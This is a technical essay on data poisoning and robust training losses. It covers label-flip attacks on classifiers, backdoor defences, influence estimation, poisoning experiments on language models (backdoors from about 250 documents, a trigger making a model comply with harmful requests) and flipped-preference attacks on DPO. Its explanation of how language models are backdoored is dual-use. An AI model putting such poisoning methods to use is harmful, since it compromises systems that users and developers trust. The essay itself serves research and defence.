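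Gupta and colleagues tested every combination of three losses for computing the upper bound and the same three for training the victim's model. The losses were hinge, logistic and modified Huber, which is a squared hinge that becomes linear for badly misclassified points. On census data, the attacker did best under every loss by changing as many labels as the upper bound gave. Adding further random changes sharply reduced accuracy without making the target more likely to change class. They saw similar trends on the other 14 data sets.

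This is evidence that an attacker needn't know which of these three losses the victim uses. It is much weaker evidence that the loss doesn't matter, because the pull of a badly misclassified point levels off under all three, and the comparison includes neither squared loss nor a redescending loss.

The size of the bound can also mislead. For handwritten digits, it averaged about 11 of 1,404 labels, but changing those labels gave the target the desired class only 17% of the time. The 15 data sets divide quite cleanly:

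| Data sets | Average upper bound, as a share of labels | Targets that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% to 32% | 93% to 100% |
| 7 | 1% to 11% | 17% to 61% |

Small bounds can fail because the definition requires only that some classifier fits the altered labels and misclassifies the target. Training may instead find a classifier that fits the same labels but classifies the target correctly.

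### Poison that a network learns first

Early in training, backdoored examples have lower loss than clean ones, whereas bad data usually has higher loss. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks in turn and trained the same network with cross-entropy each time. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. For six of them, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes.

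The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because they all share a trigger that predicts their label, while clean photographs of trucks, for example, resemble each other only loosely. Stronger attacks made the loss fall faster, and Li, Koren and colleagues argue that a backdoor must be easy to learn to work with little poison.

Simply deleting the examples with the lowest losses didn't work, for two reasons. First, the loss on poisoned examples drops fast only on average, so deletion misses some of them, and those can be enough, since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Second, after longer training, many clean examples also have low losses.

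Their defence therefore changes the loss. Early in training, it reverses the gradient of any example whose cross-entropy falls below 0.5, that is, whose p rises above about 0.61. This keeps the loss on clean examples from falling much further, but the loss on poisoned examples, which the network learns faster, tends to keep falling. After 20 passes, the defence isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. It then trains normally on the rest and raises the loss on the isolated examples, so the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

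Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The best competing defence left a success rate of 20.4%, with an accuracy of 80.4%. Even with half of the training set poisoned, isolating 1% of the set reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later confirmed in *BackdoorBench* that the loss on poisoned training images drops fast in most cases, and faster with stronger triggers and higher poison fractions. But in some runs with BadNets, an attack that uses a small visible patch, the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the backdoor worked well at test time. They suggest that random cropping during training may have cut off the patch.

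A more serious exception was an attack that leaves all labels correct. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated were all clean, whereas random selection would have found about 25 poisoned ones. With 10% poisoned, all 500 isolated images were poisoned. The attack can use only images of the target class, which make up 10% of CIFAR-10. At 5%, half of that class is still clean, so the network must still learn the class's ordinary features. At 10%, every training image of the class carries the trigger, which may explain the abrupt change.

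Wu and colleagues conclude that more poison can make an attack easier to stop, because it makes the differences between poisoned and clean examples clearer. In the linear regression experiments, more poison made the attack harder for TRIM to stop, because it moved the line that TRIM used to assess the points.

### What robust losses do to low-loss poison

A loss that gives less weight to high-loss examples does not protect against poison that the network has already learned. The table shows the factor by which each robust loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient for four illustrative examples. For the tilted loss, the factors are the weights before they are rescaled to sum to 1.

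| Example | p | Cross-entropy loss | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Absolute error (halved) | Tilt of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned poison | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Common clean example | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Rare clean example | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Random wrong label | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

All three losses reduce the weight of randomly mislabeled examples, as intended. They also reduce the weight of rare clean examples, whose loss is high only because the training set contains few like them, and they leave poisoned examples at almost full weight. Methods that discard the worst-fitting examples, and boosting algorithms that stop fitting them, have the same problems.

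The discount may even help the model learn the backdoor. At the start of training on ten classes, p is about 0.1 for every example, so a robust loss discounts them all equally. The examples with the trigger improve first, so they regain their full weight sooner and then make up a larger share of the total gradient than they would under cross-entropy. This is a prediction from the formulas. The loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* don't test it because they come from training with cross-entropy.

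Once the network has learned the poisoned examples, they have little influence on training in absolute terms under any of these losses, because their loss derivative is close to zero. But the backdoor stays in the network unless something counteracts it, and clean images may not, because they lack the trigger.

### The influence of points with small losses

The same near-zero derivative causes errors in methods that trace a prediction back to its training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, show this with a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as airplanes.

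Networks trained without the added zeros classified new zeros almost at random, with an error rate of 47.5%, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes. The 150 added zeros clearly determined that prediction, yet none of the four standard influence estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential training examples, and one ranked frogs highest.

All four estimators multiply a training example's loss derivative by some measure of its similarity to the test example. During training, the loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the loss on the photographs, so the zeros' loss derivatives were also tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for a model with one output, a lower loss means a smaller derivative under a class of convex losses that includes squared and logistic loss.

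Suppose a poisoned example has p = 0.999 and a similarity of 1 to the test example, while a clean one has p = 0.7 and a similarity of 0.05. Under cross-entropy, their derivatives have sizes 0.001 and 0.3, so their estimated influences are 0.001 and 0.015. The clean example ranks higher, with 15 times the estimated influence, although it has almost nothing in common with the test example.

The estimate is right in a sense, because slightly changing the weight of one of 150 similar zeros would change very little while the other 149 have the same effect on the network. Two copies of a bad leverage point masked each other in Cook's distance in the same way. Finding the cause of a prediction requires considering the whole group.

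Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, which they call renormalisation, divides each gradient by its own length, leaving only its direction. In the numerical example, the two influences become 1 and 0.05. On the frogs, airplanes and zeros, renormalisation improved every estimator's ranking, raising the area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25. This area is 1 when all the poison ranks above all the clean data. The best method averages the renormalised similarity over several stages of training.

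They also tested the rankings on ordinary data by removing the examples ranked most influential for a test image and retraining the network. Removing the examples chosen by a renormalised estimator made the network misclassify the image at least as often, on average, as removing those chosen by the original version. This is stronger evidence than the zeros because it measures the effect of removing a group and doesn't depend on an artificial attack.

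Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients still matter, since they have large effects on the model, but object that the usual estimates consider almost nothing else. SEVER, the regression filter that ranks points by their gradients, has the same problem in a flexible network, because poisoned points that the network has fitted have almost no gradient.

### Outliers in loss, in input and in neither

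A randomly mislabelled photograph is an ordinary input, but it is an outlier in loss because the network assigns its label a low probability, at least until it memorises the example. Robust losses and trimming are designed for such outliers, and the label-noise experiments measure how well they work.

The handwritten zeros are outliers in input. They look nothing like frogs or airplanes, but the network fits them so easily that their loss is far below average. The remote points in the single-point backdoor theorems are of this kind too. A loss that discounts large errors can't help against such points, but checking the inputs or the network's features might. In the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* tests, two detectors that look for unusual features were good at finding poison with small, local triggers but did poorly on four attacks, most of which spread a complex trigger over the whole image.

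The stealthy regression points had ordinary inputs and ordinary residuals, and the label changes in Gupta and colleagues' experiments come close to this in classification. The changed examples have genuine inputs, and by definition some linear classifier fits all the altered labels. If training finds that classifier, every changed example falls on the side of the boundary that matches its new label. Gupta and colleagues also tried cleaning the labels by comparing examples with their nearest neighbours. This raised the average number of label changes an attacker would need on only two of the 15 data sets and lowered it on the other 13.

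## Experiments on language models

A language model processes text as tokens and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training minimises the cross-entropy of these predictions, with the token that followed as the correct class. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, is therefore classification with tens of thousands of classes, and a poisoned document is a series of examples with bad labels.

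None of these labels can act as an extreme outlier, because the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's own score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Suppose the model gives an ordinary token a probability of 0.05 and a random one a probability of 1 in 50,000. Their losses are 3.0 and 10.8, but their gradients have magnitudes of 0.95 and almost exactly 1. The damage therefore depends mainly on how many bad tokens there are and whether clean text counteracts them.

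The usual measure of general damage is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. An average loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Poison can raise perplexity on clean text, but poison that implants a trigger can leave it almost unchanged.

### Damage to clean text

Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text. The poison consisted of short exchanges in which a fixed trigger came before either random text or an answer in French. They were measuring overall damage, so they used larger poison fractions than backdoor research does.

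The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, compared with the clean twin, approximately followed a power law:

rise ≈ C × ε^a

When damage is proportional to the poison fraction raised to the power a, halving the fraction halves the damage if a is 1 and quarters it if a is 2. The fitted exponent was generally not a whole number, and it changed during training. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

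At the end of the planned training budget, both a and C were higher for larger models. Whether a larger model is more fragile than a smaller one can still depend on the poison fraction ε. For example, a model with C = 1 and a = 1 is damaged more than one with C = 5 and a = 1.5 when ε is below 4%, and less above 4%.

Some of the measured damage may come from the reduction in clean text rather than from the poison's content. The poisoned and clean twins train on the same number of tokens, so a model with 10% poison sees 10% less clean text. Training a third model on only the reduced amount of clean text would separate the two effects.

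### Why a smooth objective gives ε squared

A whole-number exponent is what ordinary calculus would suggest. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss, and let H be the curvature of the clean loss there. The poisoned objective is (1 − ε) × (clean loss) + ε × (poison loss). At θ₀ the clean loss has no gradient, so the only force on the parameters is ε × g, where g is the gradient of the poison loss. The parameters move until the curvature of the clean loss balances that force:

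shift ≈ −ε × H⁻¹g

This is the influence function again, and it is proportional to ε. But θ₀ is the bottom of a valley in the clean loss, so a small move raises that loss only in proportion to the square of the distance:

rise in clean loss ≈ ½ × shift′ × H × shift = ½ε² × g′H⁻¹g

Halder and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the clean test loss may have a different curvature from the training loss. Their proof requires smooth losses with positive curvature in every direction. A small rise in loss nearly equals the relative rise in perplexity, so the same power applies to both.

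In the twenty-point example, the clean points lie on y = x at inputs of 1 and −1. If a fraction ε of the data lies at (1, −1), the least-squares slope is 1 − 2ε, and the mean squared error on clean points is 4ε². Increasing the poison fraction from 1% to 10% raises this error a hundredfold, from 0.0004 to 0.04.

The choice of loss can greatly change the constant in front of ε². With the poison at (1, −1000), the clean error is 1,002,001 × ε² under squared loss, but about ε² under Huber loss with a threshold of 1 when ε is small. The exponent is 2 in both cases, so one can't judge from a measured exponent how well a loss function limits the damage.

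### Heavy tails and fractional powers

Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents by combining heavy-tailed data with truncation. In heavy-tailed data, rare examples are large enough to carry a noticeable share of the signal. Truncation scales down any example larger than a threshold τ. Lowering τ reduces the harm from poisoned examples but loses more of the clean signal.

Suppose the error from lost signal shrinks like τ^(−β) as the threshold τ rises, while the error from poison grows like ε × τ^γ, where ε is the poison fraction. The two errors are equal in size when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Clean loss grows with the square of the error, so the damage is proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)), and this exponent is always below 2. The fractional power appears because the best threshold changes with ε; with a fixed threshold, the shift due to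 poison would be proportional to ε as before.

The exact analysis covers a linear regression with squared loss, in which each example gives information about only one coefficient. It allows a ridge penalty, but the main result sets the penalty to zero. The size of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. The attacker gives poisoned points ordinary inputs but the most extreme targets the threshold permits, which makes them vertical outliers.

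When q = 4 and the number of examples per coefficient stays fixed as the data set grows, most coefficients receive no poison if ε is small. The few that do have errors proportional to τ, because they have too few clean examples to offset the poison. The damage is then the sum of a term proportional to τ^(−4) from lost signal and a term proportional to ε × τ² from poison. These terms balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/6), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(4/6), an exponent of about 0.667.

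If the number of examples per coefficient goes to infinity first, every coefficient receives some poison, diluted by much clean data. The error in each coefficient has one term proportional to τ^(−3) and another proportional to ε × τ. These balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/4), so the error is proportional to ε^0.75 and the damage to ε^1.5. The general formulas are q/(q + 2) and 2 − 2/q, and simulations agreed with both.

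| Case | Exponent | Fall in damage when ε drops from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples per coefficient, q = 4 | 0.667 | 22-fold |
| Ample examples per coefficient, q = 4 | 1.5 | 1,000-fold |
| Smooth objective, no adaptive truncation | 2 | 10,000-fold |

Cutting the poison fraction helps far less when there are few examples per coefficient. The order reverses only for very heavy tails, with q below about 1.24.

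### The link to language models

Nobody truncates examples in this way when training a language model. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping after a finite time has a similar effect. Near a late checkpoint, a model trained for a time T learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of what remains in a direction with curvature λ. This fraction is over 99% when λT is 5 and under 10% when λT is 0.1, so the model learns little in the flattest directions. If there are enough nearly flat directions, 1/λ has a heavy tail and T acts as the threshold.

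They found signs of such a tail in a model with 168 million parameters. The derivation also needs assumptions about how the clean signal and the poison spread over the flat directions, and they say that several of these have not yet been confirmed by experiment.

Some of the fitted exponents also have a simpler explanation. At any fixed training time, the paper's expansion of the damage contains only terms in ε and ε². The fractional power appears when training time grows as the poison fraction shrinks, but the experiments compare models at the same training time. To apply the fractional power to these experiments, the paper assumes that the training runs lasted about as long as the time at which the competing terms balance.

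But a sum of the two terms can look like a fractional power. For instance, ε + 10ε² rises from 0.011 at a poison fraction of 1% to 0.2 at 10%, an average exponent of 1.26. Exponents below 1 need another explanation, such as damage that levels off at high poison fractions. The fits are good evidence that damage doesn't follow ε² over the range tested, but weak evidence about why. Halder and colleagues call for more experiments at small ε.

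### Backdoors from 250 documents

The fraction of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to whether an implanted trigger will work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and some additional smaller models on half or double that amount. The attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each setting.

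The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's generated text. Text was visibly degraded when perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it from the poisoning.

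Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switches the output from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training, they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.

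The attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled a large part of each batch, perhaps because the model has to be trained on poison in a certain number of separate steps. More complex behaviour may also need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

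### Why a backdoor can leave average damage small

These results are compatible with small average damage because the backdoor's success is measured only on text containing the trigger, while average loss is measured on the whole test set. Suppose a trigger affects one token in a million in a test set and raises the loss on that token from 3 to 11. The average loss rises by only 0.000008, and perplexity by 0.0008%, even though the backdoor works every time.

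The ε² result also doesn't cover such a backdoor when the loss on the clean data has no curvature in the direction of the trigger. If the model in the twenty-point example has a second input that is zero in all the clean data, one poisoned example with inputs (0, 1) and a target of 5 sets the second coefficient to 5, regardless of the number of clean points. Predictions on clean data stay the same because the second input is zero there.

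A language model is more complicated than the example because it uses the same parameters for triggered and ordinary text. But the example suggests why extra clean text may dilute a rare trigger so little. If the model trains on each document once, adding clean text doesn't change the number of poisoned documents it trains on. Most of that clean text also provides no information about what should follow the trigger.

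Both studies vary the model size, the amount of data and the poison, but keep the training loss the same, so they can't show whether another loss would have reduced the damage. Testing this would require training the same model on the same poisoned text twice, once with cross-entropy and once with an alternative loss. An incident in a deployed system would answer the question only if the developer had also trained a second model with a different loss.

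### Flipped preferences

Researchers have compared losses in a later stage of training, where models learn from human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. The score of a response is β × log(its probability under the model / its probability under the starting model), where β is a constant. The margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and the loss is the logistic loss of that margin. A flipped preference is therefore equivalent to a wrong label in two-class classification.

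Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, calculate the influence of a flipped pair under several losses. They list it as bounded under DPO and unbounded under IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss. As with any logistic loss, the pull under DPO levels off at 1 and never declines.

Two established corrections, which both assume a flip rate c, don't make the pull of a badly fitted pair fade either. With c at 0.4, conservative DPO lowers the limit of this pull from 1 to 0.6, while R-DPO raises it to 3. R-DPO corrects for random flips on average, but it does so by strengthening the pull of each badly fitted pair.

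The paper's own loss, Hölder-DPO, is redescending. Its influence function multiplies the DPO gradient by p^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded preference and γ is usually 2. When p is 0.01 and γ is 2, this reduces the gradient's weight from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Generalised cross-entropy has the same kind of factor.

Redescending losses can stall when p starts close to zero for every example, as it does for an image classifier with 100 classes. DPO avoids this because the model starts out identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero, every p is 0.5, and all pairs start with the same weight. If most labels are right and the flips are random, the correct pairs can move the model first, and the flipped pairs then lose influence.

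Fujisawa and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping 40% of the preferences in a multilingual dialogue data set. The table gives the win rate, which is the share of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the data set's chosen response.

| Loss | 8-billion-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
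| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The gain over DPO is about five percentage points on each model. This is evidence that changing only the loss can help a language model, but the gain is modest for such a high flip rate. The main tests do not include IPO, so only the theory supports the contrast between squared and logistic loss.

The claim that no earlier method is redescending also looks doubtful. As printed in the paper, the Dr. DPO objective is a logistic loss with a negative tilt, which makes it redescending. Its lower win rates may partly come from small batches, since a tilt weights each example only relative to others in the same batch.

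### Finding the flipped pairs

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find wrong labels, by selecting the pairs with the lowest p. In a test on film reviews with 40% of the preferences flipped, the default γ of 2 gave an estimated flip rate of only 24%, but 93% of the selected pairs were flipped. With γ at 6, the estimate rose to 41% and the precision fell to 83%.

This works best when one response is clearly better. If people would choose either response half the time, p is about 0.5 whichever response the label favors, so a flipped label can't be detected from p. The film-review test excluded close pairs in advance, which made the task easier.

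On Anthropic's HH data set of human preferences, with no labels deliberately flipped, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspected pairs improved results with every loss tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the removed pairs, both responses gave information in answer to a harmful request that a good model would refuse. Such pairs may be poor training material even if nobody flipped their labels.

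Random label flips don't test a defense against an attacker who chooses which preferences to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a weighted DPO loss to defend against such an attacker. It ranks pairs by the distance between the features of their two responses and gives less weight to those with the largest distances. Flipping a label reverses the direction of the feature difference but doesn't change its length, so the attacker can't change a pair's rank by flipping it. In effect, the method limits leverage, which a redescending loss does not. It needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and it may also give less weight to unflipped pairs whose responses differ a lot.

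*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each preference pair's label was flipped. A pair with an estimate of 0 keeps its ordinary DPO gradient, and one with an estimate of 0.5 has no effect. Above 0.5, the gradient can reverse, and the model then learns the opposite preference. Reversing the gradient recovers information that trimming would discard, but if the estimate is wrong, the model can learn the opposite of a correct label.
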